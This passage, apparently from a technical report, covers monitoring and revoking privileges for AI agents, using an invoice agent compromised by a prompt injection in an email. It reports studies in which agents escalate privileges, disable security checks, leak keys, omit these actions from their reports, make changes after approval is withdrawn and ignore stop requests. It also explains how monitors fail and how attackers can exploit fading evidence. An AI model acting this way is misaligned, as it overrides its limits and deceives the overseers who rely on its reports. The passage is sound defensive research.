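Repeated alarms are easiest to combine by using odds, the probability that the task is compromised divided by the probability that it isn't. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio *r*:

*r* = probability of the evidence if the task is compromised / probability if it is honest

For the monitor above, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one alarm raises them to 0.009, a probability of 0.9%. A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 0.81, a probability of about 45%, which is enough to justify every response in the table. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to nearly 99%.

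Two alarms are independent if the first makes the second no more likely, both among honest tasks and among compromised ones. Alarms about the same email are rarely independent. If an invoice's odd formatting confused the monitor once, it will probably do so again. Suppose that after one alarm, the monitor raises a second in half of honest tasks and 95% of compromised ones. The second alarm's likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and the probability of compromise rises from 0.9% to only 1.7%. A system that assumed independence would calculate 45% and end the session when it should only have narrowed privileges.

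Using different monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. *Many Steps into One (2026)*, a paper about agents that reuse their past work, cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated, so two judges may misread an invoice in the same way. A company can measure this by running both monitors on its honest tasks and counting how often both raise a false alarm. If each has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both should flag about 1 honest task in 10,000. If both flag 1 in 200, multiplying their separate likelihood ratios overstates the evidence from a joint alarm by a factor of 50, assuming they detect compromised tasks independently.

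### Testing after every call

A monitor that scores every tool call produces a stream of evidence, and the company needs a rule for when it has enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, provided the classic one. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The tester chooses a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f* for the whole test. The tester concludes that something is wrong if *R* reaches *d*/*f*, and that nothing is wrong if *R* falls to (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). While *R* is between these limits, the tester waits for the next observation.

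Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used this method to find scanners, computers that probe a network for weaknesses. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connection attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless computer's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each success a ratio of 1/4. For a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the upper limit is 99. Three failures in a row bring *R* to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which exceeds the limit.

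In records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test flagged all 122 known scanners after an average of four connection attempts. It also flagged 33 of the 2,811 computers that Jung and colleagues had classed as benign. They acknowledge that this classification was nearly circular because it relied on the same failed connections as the test. The test also assumes that the outcomes of connection attempts are independent. A scanner whose attempts alternately failed and succeeded would never reach either limit.

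Wald's test works poorly for an agent that starts honest and changes partway through. Suppose, with invented rates, that a monitor flags 40% of an agent's calls after an attack and 2% of its calls before. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a quiet call has a ratio of 0.60/0.98, or 0.612. With the same limits as in the scanning example, the invoice agent would pass the test as honest after ten quiet calls, or two invoices, long before the malicious email arrived. If the test continued, it would take 15 flags to cancel out the 90 quiet calls from the first 18 invoices.

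The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with a running total called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds the logarithm of each likelihood ratio but never falls below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln *r*ₙ)

In this example, CUSUM adds 3.00 to the score for each flag and subtracts 0.49 for each quiet call. The score can't fall below zero, so good behaviour can cancel earlier suspicion but can't build up credit against later flags. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, a threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.91, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 honest calls before a false alarm. CUSUM doesn't require a base rate. No other method with as few false alarms detects a change faster under one strict definition of delay, which assumes the worst moment for the change and the worst preceding data. That result requires independent observations and known flag rates.

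To use the cost rule, the company needs a probability rather than a running total. The same survey gives a formula, due to Albert Shiryaev, for a change that may begin at any step. If *ρ* is the chance that an honest agent becomes compromised at the next call, the update is

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*

new *p* = *qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

The first line accounts for a possible change since the last call, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new evidence. If 1 task in 10,000 is compromised and each task has 200 calls, *ρ* is about 1 in 2 million per call. The table shows both measures over six calls after a long quiet stretch.

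| Call | Monitor | CUSUM total | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 0 | 0.00008% |
| 2 | Flag | 3.00 | 0.0026% |
| 3 | Quiet | 2.51 | 0.0016% |
| 4 | Flag | 5.50 | 0.033% |
| 5 | Quiet | 5.01 | 0.020% |
| 6 | Flag | 8.01 | 0.41% |

The CUSUM total crosses its threshold at the sixth call, when the probability of compromise is only 0.41%. Under the cost rule, that probability justifies pausing payments and outgoing mail but not ending the session. A company that treated a CUSUM alarm as proof of an attack would respond far too harshly.

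Sequential tests also take time. With these flag rates, CUSUM needs about eight calls on average to detect an attack, but the attack in the hidden text takes only two calls to steal $4,800 and send out the ledger. The method is better suited to gradual harm. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a CUSUM to signs of trouble in agents' behaviour, such as loops and repeated tool errors. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of a simpler method that judged each step separately when a run had three or fewer steps left after the failure began, and 40 points higher when it had nine or more. In an outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

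The test can also be slow if its assumptions are wrong. In the example, the CUSUM total tends to rise only if the monitor flags more than 14% of a compromised agent's calls. If the true rate is 10% instead of the assumed 40%, the total tends to drift back to zero, and an alarm requires a chance cluster of flags. *Many Steps into One* points out that analyses of how CUSUM performs under incorrect assumptions usually take for granted that the total rises after the change.

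### False alarms over a long task

If a monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of honest steps, independently, the share of honest tasks with at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Even if every compromised task raised an alarm, knowing only that a task had raised one would increase the probability of compromise from 0.01% to just 0.025%, about an eighth of the probability needed to justify pausing payments. To limit false alarms to 1% of 500-step tasks, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step.

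A better approach is to set the threshold for whole tasks from the start. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for scores that predict whether an agent will complete its task correctly. At each step, it estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. It computes this ratio for the whole sequence, so it doesn't treat the scores as independent. It then finds the highest ratio that each successful run in a calibration set reached and sets the threshold from those peaks. If new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the limit on false alarms holds however many times the system checks.

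In one test on question answering, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. Their method caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successful runs. Using the raw scores without calibrating to that limit caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successful runs. Setting a threshold from the peaks of the raw scores flagged 12% of the successful runs but caught only 36% of the failures, so the likelihood ratio helped the method catch many more failures. Calibrating each score as a probability did not keep false alarms within the limit, because a score can be accurate at every step and still cross a threshold at some point in too many runs.

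A 40% limit is far too lenient for removing access in most settings, and detecting incorrect answers is different from detecting attacks. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs as future work. A stricter limit would also require much more data. To be 95% sure of flagging no more than 0.1% of honest tasks, a company using this method would need at least 2,995 honest tasks for calibration, counting whole tasks rather than individual calls.

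Such thresholds may not transfer to another agent. Dubey also set thresholds from the peak scores of healthy runs. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model flagged 75% of healthy runs when used on a Llama model doing the same work, and it distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Recalibrating the monitor on the Llama model raised its AUROC from 0.527 to 0.885.

### When should access come back?

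If the system uses the same threshold to remove and restore a privilege, the agent may regain access almost immediately. In the six-call example, the probability of compromise ended at 0.41%. Two more quiet calls would lower it to 0.15%, below the 0.20% threshold for pausing payments. At two seconds per call, the agent would regain access to payments after four seconds. If the score hovered around the threshold, access would switch on and off repeatedly, incurring some of the cost *C* each time.

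Setting a lower threshold for restoration reduces the switching. If the probability had to fall to 0.01%, the agent would need eight quiet calls, but that is still only 16 seconds. Those calls are also weaker evidence than they look, because the calculation assumes that a compromised agent would keep triggering flags 40% of the time. A compromised agent that has lost access to payments may have nothing suspicious left to do, so it could look just like an honest agent until its access returned. Each quiet call would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change the probability.

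Restoring a privilege therefore requires different evidence from removing it. Having a clerk read the nineteenth email and check the account number with the supplier provides far more information than another 20 calls with low monitor scores. If the company starts a new session instead, it should keep the suspicious email out of the agent's context. The $10 cost of pausing payments assumes that somebody makes these checks or starts a new session reasonably soon.

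Some systems make old evidence count for less over time, for example by multiplying the running total by 0.9 at every step, which halves it about every seven steps. This is sensible for a brief burst of unusual activity, but less so when the monitor has detected a hidden instruction, because the instruction remains in the agent's context and could still affect it 50 calls later. That evidence should keep its weight until someone checks it or removes the text. Fading also helps an attacker who can wait between suspicious steps.

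### Reducing a score to three levels

A risk message limited to LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, as in CAEP, has only two boundaries, but the invoice agent's four responses have thresholds of 0.20%, 0.25%, 2.3% and 9.1%. If MEDIUM begins at 0.20% and HIGH at 2.3%, the first two responses can share a boundary with little loss. But the bank and the mailbox would receive HIGH for both 3% and 50%, so the mailbox would have to cut off reading at 2.3%, well below the 9.1% threshold, or not at all.

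Levels also make it harder to combine evidence. If the ledger service has a suspicious signal of its own and receives MEDIUM from the company's monitor, it can't calculate how much MEDIUM should change the odds. The sender could fix this by publishing how often each level occurs in compromised and honest tasks. Suppose 30% of compromised tasks and 5% of honest ones reach MEDIUM as their highest level, while 60% and 0.5% reach HIGH. The likelihood ratios are then 6 for MEDIUM and 120 for HIGH, and the ledger service can multiply its odds by the ratio for the level it receives. It still has to account for whether its own signal and the company's monitor are reacting to the same thing.

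Some designs report both an estimate and its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model (2025)* proposes a language-model judge that gives each request a risk score and an uncertainty score. The system approves the request automatically only if both scores are below their thresholds, which are 8.0 and 0.6 in the paper's example. Otherwise, a human reviews it. Uncertainty is a good reason to ask a human, who can reduce it, but it matters less when the system must decide at once. For example, if *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.7%, its average is 0.9%, and pausing payments is worthwhile on average, just as it would be if *p* were known to be 0.9%.

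### The inputs nobody knows well

The arithmetic is reliable only if its inputs are, and the monitor's error rates vary widely enough between tests that the decision can change. Dubey's analysis initially assumed that a language-model judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey measured a real judge, the rates were 54.8% and 5.2%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm fell from 45 to about 10.5. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one alarm at the measured rates would imply a 0.1% probability of compromise, which is too low to justify even pausing payments.

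The assumption that scores are independent is also weak, because each of an agent's steps depends on the ones before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models (2026)* suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the previous scores. This is more realistic, but it requires learning what that dependence looks like in honest tasks. The rates may also fail to hold against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

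The base rate is the least certain input. Axelsson called the base rates in the intrusion example subjective and hoped that later work would measure them. *PreAct-Bench (2026)* tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions before they happen. It uses a base rate of 8%, the rate of malicious requests from users, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses no more than 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that misses 25% of the bad cases just meets this standard with a false positive rate of 2.8%. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, only 0.27% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

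A company's own records may not be enough to estimate how often its agent is compromised. If the company carefully checks 10,000 tasks and finds no compromise, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Checking fewer tasks or missing some attacks raises that limit. The rate can also change overnight if an attacker starts sending the same malicious invoice to many companies. It is probably higher for emails from strangers than for emails from regular suppliers.

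The cost rule can tolerate some of this uncertainty. The table shows the best response to one alarm from the original monitor, given the hypothetical costs for the invoice agent.

| Base rate | Probability after one alarm | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | End the session |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | Pause payments and outgoing mail |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Pause payments and outgoing mail |
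| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | Change nothing |

The best response is the same for any base rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 36,000, so the company needs only a rough estimate. Whatever the base rate, the company should remove privileges in order from the lowest ratio of *C* to *L* to the highest, because privileges with lower ratios reach their thresholds sooner as the evidence grows.

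## Which privileges should be removed first, and what happens to the task?

A company should start with the privileges that could do the most damage and that the agent needs least for its remaining work. Under the cost rule, the invoice agent would first lose the ability to make payments and send outgoing email. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that a system should need more confidence before allowing less reversible actions, because reversibility determines whether a mistake has any remedy. Their approach doesn't require putting a price on every loss.

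*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for the non-compensable ones. A company can do this before any monitor raises an alarm. But reversibility alone can be a misleading guide to how much harm an action does. A $5 payment to a fraudster is irreversible but trivial, while a clerk might need days to restore a month of deleted ledger entries from a backup.

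### Eight responses to one alarm

The table lists possible responses roughly from mildest to strongest. In each case, the monitor raises an alarm after the invoice agent reads the nineteenth email but before the agent acts on the hidden text.

| Response | Harm prevented | Reversing it | Cost to an honest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the call and ask the agent to reconsider | The payment, if the agent changes its mind | Immediate | Seconds |
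| Lower the payment limit to $100 | Most of the $4,800, but not the ledger leak | Immediate | Larger invoices wait |
| Require human approval for payments and email | Both, if the clerk notices | Immediate | Up to 42 approvals for the last 21 invoices |
| Make all access read-only | Payments, email and false ledger entries | Easy | The agent can only prepare the work |
| Cut outgoing network access | Payments, email and leaks through web requests | Easy | No payments, confirmations or supplier look-ups |
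| Switch to a weaker model | Uncertain | Easy | More mistakes |
| Freeze the agent and save its state | Everything, while the freeze lasts | Easy if the saved state is complete | All 21 invoices wait |
| End the task | Everything from then on | Hard, since a new session must work out what the old one did | All 21 invoices wait, and someone must sort out unfinished steps |

The order is only approximate. An agent with read-only access can still request web pages, so it could leak the ledger by putting the data in a URL. Cutting outgoing network access prevents this leak, but the agent can still write false entries in an internal ledger. Asking the agent to reconsider, as Du and colleagues' system does, helps more when the agent has made an honest mistake than when it has accepted an attacker's instructions.

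After a single alarm, when the probability of compromise is 0.9%, the company could hold the payment, suspend payments and outgoing email, and limit web access to known suppliers' sites. The agent would keep reading and recording invoices, because ledger entries are easy to correct if the software keeps old versions. A clerk would check the nineteenth invoice and pay it along with the other 21. If an independent monitor also raised an alarm, the company could freeze the agent. While the facts are unclear, freezing is usually better than ending the task, because it preserves the agent's context for inspection.

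### Falling back to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is a deployed example of reducing capability instead of refusing. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal. It set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests, but Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5% of sessions.

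Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and other content the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can trigger the switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers remain active after that, and the original request may trigger them again if it is still in the conversation. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

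Anthropic originally restricted help with building frontier AI models without telling users, but made those fallbacks visible too after researchers complained (Fortune, 2026). Silently downgrading an agent would be especially confusing, because its operator might blame the resulting mistakes on the instructions or the data.

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's capabilities, such as finding software flaws. In the invoice case, the danger comes from the agent's permissions, so a weaker model that kept them could send $4,800 to the wrong account just as easily.

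The harm to honest work can also be much greater than the average suggests. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how agents respond when they lose authority partway through harmless service tasks. Anthropic's API refused 107 of Fable 5's 288 runs under its cybersecurity category. A flagged API request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback.

### Credentials that holders can restrict but not widen

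A short-lived token limits how long an agent keeps a privilege, but the company may want to restrict that privilege before the token expires. Macaroons are credentials designed for this. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build them with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. If the bank has a secret key *K*, it can issue a credential and someone can then add two restrictions:

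code₀ = HMAC(*K*, credential number)

code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "payment ≤ $100")

code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "time ≤ 15:00")

The credential contains its number, the restrictions and only the latest code. Anyone who holds it can add a restriction without contacting the bank, by using that code as the next key. Removing a restriction would require an earlier code, which the holder can't recover. The bank knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check that each payment meets every restriction. This design suits a remove-only rule, since no monitor score could widen the credential.

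However, adding a restriction creates a new credential and leaves the old one valid. If the agent already holds the $5,000 version, giving it a $100 version doesn't lower its limit. The company could keep the original in its gateway, or make it expire within seconds. Macaroons can also require fresh proof from another service, and Birgisson and colleagues mention revocation checks and risk analysis as uses. The bank could require each payment to include proof, at most ten seconds old, that the agent's risk was acceptable. Once the risk rose, the company would stop issuing proofs. At two seconds per call, the agent could make about five more calls before the last proof expired.

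A gateway that checks every call can still check too early. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a call for human approval, but Santos-Grueiro found that it then runs the call without checking whether the approval still holds. In 23 test runs where the situation changed between approval and execution, all 28 of the agents' writes went through without valid authority. When Santos-Grueiro added a check before execution and another inside the service's own write operation, the system refused all 28. In separate speed tests, operations took about 50 milliseconds, and the system that selected and checked the authorization made them less than a millisecond slower on average than a direct check did.

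### Sub-agents and queued work

An agent can delegate parts of its task to other agents. If the company lowers the invoice agent's total spending limit to $100 but each of its two payment sub-agents may also spend $100, the sub-agents can spend $200 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two buyers. It proposes a shared allowance. Before buying, a sub-agent must check what remains and reserve its share in one indivisible step, so that two sub-agents can't both claim the last item.

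A new restriction also has to reach sub-agents that already exist. If the company adds a restriction to the main agent's macaroon in the afternoon, the copy that a sub-agent received that morning won't contain it. Bhatia and Neuman point out that services can verify such credentials offline, which is convenient but makes them hard to revoke everywhere at once without an online check.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why stopping the main agent may not be enough. Before it stops, an agent can queue a message and reserve something with an outside provider. Even after the company cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the action. Shutting down every connected worker would go too far, because some may also be serving another department under separate authority.

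Zhu and Wang's protocol stops new grants of authority, places a barrier at every service that could still complete an action, and accounts for messages in transit. A shared worker can continue only after switching explicitly to authority that doesn't depend on the revoked grant. The protocol reports whether the revoked authority is finished, still active, or undetermined, and never treats a timeout as success. In a small test suite, a scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only stopped new grants. Two runs that also used barriers blocked it. The tests involved no outside providers, and a real provider such as a bank would have to support the barrier.

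### What removal can't undo

Revoking mailbox access stops future reads, but whatever the agent has already read stays in its context, and perhaps in stored notes or a sub-agent's memory. If the agent has read the ledger, removing ledger access won't stop a leak, but removing outgoing email and web access might. If it has copied a password, the company has to change the password.

Revocation also doesn't recall a request the agent has already submitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that stopping such a request from taking effect requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. If the invoice agent has sent a payment order, the company needs to call the bank as well as revoke the agent's credential. An email sent to an outside address usually can't be recalled.

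If the agent loses its connection after ordering a payment but before the bank replies, it's unclear whether the supplier has been paid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. A clerk who then pays the invoice may be paying the supplier a second time.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that blocks an action with an unknown outcome from being automatically repeated until there is enough evidence of what happened. For a payment, the clerk could look up the order's unique number at the bank. If the bank tracks such numbers, sending the same order again under the same number has no further effect. The company's software should store the exact order for resending, because an agent asked to try again may write a slightly different one.

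### Sagas and checkpoints

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, a general method for handling long transactions. A saga divides a transaction into steps, each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. For an invoice, it would send the supplier a correction, request a refund, and reverse the ledger entry. These actions don't restore the earlier state exactly, since the supplier has read the first email and may refuse the refund.

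SagaLLM, a 2025 system for planning by language models, creates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes it for relying on a language model to find the details those actions need, because the model might invent them, which in a refund request could mean a wrong amount or account. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps from stored relations between types of action and shows them before anyone approves the original action. That seems better suited to payments, because a reviewer can refuse one that has no recovery steps.

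Compensation requires privileges that the company may have just removed. An agent with read-only access can't reverse a ledger entry, but letting a possibly compromised agent issue refunds would be dangerous. *Agent libOS* treats compensation as a separate operation with its own authorization, so a clerk or a simple program could do it. Bhatia and Neuman would attach the compensating action to the credential itself, so that another company's agent would receive both together. They also worry that developers might weaken the checks that prevent mistakes if recovery is easy, although nobody has measured this in agents.

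Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause a loss that compensation can't repair. In one of Bhatia and Neuman's examples, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A monitor correctly blocks the request and ends the task, so the user forfeits the deposit. A human applicant could have negotiated or decided to share the documents. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user this choice before ending the task, with a short summary of what is complete, undone, pending and irreversible. But the user may be asleep, so freezing the task helps only if the apartment stays available until they reply.

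Safe stopping points avoid some of these problems. The company could suspend payments immediately but let the agent finish the current ledger entry. It could also save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, after each invoice. Restoring the checkpoint saved after the eighteenth invoice would remove the hidden text from the agent's context. It wouldn't change the bank's records, so the software would have to check them before letting the agent pay anyone.

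*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes.

### Agent Meltdowns

A sudden refusal may itself lead an agent to do something unsafe. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary errors when no attacker is present. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file, in an isolated environment that could simulate errors. The seven scenarios were a missing file, missing software, two forms of restricted file access, a missing web page, a page with some content missing, and a website that rejected requests as too frequent. The study covered five agent programs and nine models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

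Jha and colleagues used a language model to label the agents' behaviour with 13 categories that experts had refined. In a check, the model agreed with the experts on 96.5% of the labels. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9%), the agent planned, attempted or carried out at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Examples included searching unrelated files, evading a website's limits, and turning off a security check. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. The 406 successful runs without errors contained only one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity.

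More deliberation didn't reduce the problem, and five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common in more capable OpenAI models. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained a medium- or high-severity behaviour. A mode that told the agent to persist until it reached its goal raised the number of such behaviours from 39 to 52.

Of the seven scenarios, the two with restricted files most resemble losing a privilege. With GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases of agents seeking higher privileges in 144 runs of these two scenarios, and none in the other five. In one run, an agent that couldn't open a file searched the computer, found it could act as an administrator, and printed the system's stored settings, which included the file's secret value and the researchers' OpenAI key. The agent reported the secret value without opening the file.

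Some of the 66 cases are debatable, because the agents had broad access and could use administrator powers without a password. A user who asks for a protected file on such a computer might want the agent to use those powers. Jha and colleagues also didn't test agents that had used a privilege successfully and then lost it. Still, their results suggest that a company should check how an agent could get around a restriction before imposing it. If the invoice agent loses only the ability to make payments, it might ask a colleague by email to pay. Suspending its email access at the same time would prevent this.

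Another option is to end a run after too many steps, but Jha and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that preventing meltdowns this way made the agents much less useful.

### What should the agent be told?

Agents are much more likely to respect a loss of authority when they are clearly told about it. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, someone withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when no system enforced the rule. Fable 5's figures exclude the runs that Anthropic's API refused.

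| Model | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Qwen issued the change before the notice could arrive in 12 of its 15 failures. Giving the agents a tool to check their own status was less reliable than sending a notice. The tool reduced GPT's unauthorized changes to 2, but Sonnet still made 22, often because it didn't check. The weaker results for Qwen and Gemma are a reason to be careful about falling back to a less capable model, which may handle a restriction worse.

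The notice should also offer a permitted way to continue. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, agents lost permission to publish to the live system, but their instructions named a separately approved test system. After a refusal, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Jha and colleagues' agents had no such alternative and often improvised. The studies differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the contrast to the alternative alone, but offering one takes little effort.

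For the invoice agent, the message could be: "Payments and outgoing email are suspended. Record the remaining invoices and mark them unpaid. A clerk will pay them. Do not look for another way to pay." The software controlling the agent should send this message in the main conversation. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a request to stop during server checks. The models acknowledged the request in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation, but in none of the 20 where it appeared in a tool's output.

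However, they didn't stop in any of those 40 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs on the same setup. Having the surrounding software end the run worked in all 120 attempts across six models. Newer models may cooperate more than these older ones, but a notice should explain a restriction that the software already enforces.

### Giving privileges back

Someone responsible for payments should decide whether to restore the invoice agent's privileges, after confirming the account number through a contact already on file. An email reply wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may control the address.

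The clerk should approve a specific payment, such as "pay $1,250 to this account for this invoice", because that is safer than approving "restore payments". Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what someone had approved, and in five, an approval still applied after a script, a setting or something else relevant had changed. If the clerk restores the agent's general ability to make payments, the company should issue a new credential with an expiry time, since a copy of the old one may still exist.

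Frequent requests for approval weaken this review. At a 0.9% probability of compromise, a clerk who always restored access would be right more than 99% of the time, so they would have little reason to look closely. If the clerk became as inattentive as Anthropic's auto mode testers did in long sessions, about 95% of compromised agents that reached review would regain their privileges.

Bhatia and Neuman similarly argue that if the threshold for requesting approval is too low, people learn to approve without thinking. The company could reduce the number of requests by letting the clerk pay the remaining invoices directly. It could also occasionally include a test request that looks fraudulent to see whether the clerk notices.

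## What have tests found, and do fixed permissions do better?

Du and colleagues at Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity built RATION, a system that limits an agent according to measured risk. It is the most thoroughly tested system of this kind so far. It prevents most attacks and leaves the agent about as useful as before. But most of that protection comes from permissions that RATION sets before the task starts, and none comes from a model that watches the agent.

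### How RATION sets its limits

RATION writes a separate policy for each task, starting with the user's request. A language model called the Provisioner extracts the constraints stated in the request. These can be permitted values (send the report only to Alice), a limit on each action (at most $200 per transfer) or a limit on the total (at most three emails). The Provisioner's instructions forbid it to add others, so the protection depends on how specific the request is. If the invoice agent's user wrote "process today's invoices, and pay no more than $5,000 on any of them", the policy would cap each payment but not restrict who receives it, so it would allow the fraudulent $4,800 payment.

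RATION also uses records of honest runs. It groups earlier requests into categories, such as reviewing an account or making a payment, and lists the tools that agents used in each category. For each run, it counts the tool calls, the calls that changed data or contacted an outside party, and the tokens. It sets a threshold for each count at the 95th percentile of the earlier runs. With fewer than 20 runs in a category, the threshold is the highest value so far, which is an unreliable limit. After 16 independent runs, for example, there is a 44% chance that more than 5% of honest tasks will exceed it (0.95^16).

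A task that fits no category gets every available tool and the loosest thresholds. If the Provisioner twice fails to return a valid category, RATION grants the same access and also skips the constraints in the user's request, so a fault in the Provisioner widens the agent's permissions. A company that cared more about security than about finishing every task could make RATION refuse to start instead.

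During the task, an ordinary program with fixed rules enforces the policy. It blocks calls that break a stated constraint or use an unlisted tool, but merely holds those that would exceed a threshold. The thresholds make an agent reconsider but don't cap what it can do, because each hold raises the threshold by half. After six holds, a threshold of 10 calls has risen to about 114.

This leniency is probably necessary. Each of the three thresholds is set so that about 5% of honest tasks exceed it, which means up to 15% could exceed at least one. That rate is acceptable if the agent only has to reread its instructions when it exceeds a threshold, but not if it loses access to payments.

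### Results on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks with injected attacks. DTap covers 14 domains, including finance, travel and medicine, and an AI agent devised its attacks. AgentDyn contains open-ended tasks in which the agent has to work out the next step as it goes. AgentDojo and ASB are older and more established. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The table lists completion of the user's task separately, because the agent may complete it even when the attack succeeds. Each cell shows the result without RATION, then with it.

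| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

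Agents completed more tasks under attack with RATION than without it, probably because an agent that abandons an injected instruction can return to the user's task. The drops in the last column are within the margin of error, which is about plus or minus 12 percentage points on AgentDyn.

The DTap average combines very different results from different domains. The attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service and from 32.8% to 10.3% in finance, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. The drop in medicine may be smaller because many of the medical tasks ask for a diagnosis, and RATION doesn't check the content of an agent's answers.

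DTap is also the most informative of the four for current models. Du and colleagues chose the older GPT-4.1 for AgentDyn and AgentDojo because GPT-5.4 had attack success rates of only 0.0% and 0.2% there without any defence. The most impressive reductions in the table were therefore measured on an older model, against attacks that almost never worked on a newer one. On DTap, RATION lowered the attack success rate in most domains for GPT-5.4 and four other models, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on workplace tasks, where the rate was 32.7% without RATION and 33.6% with it.

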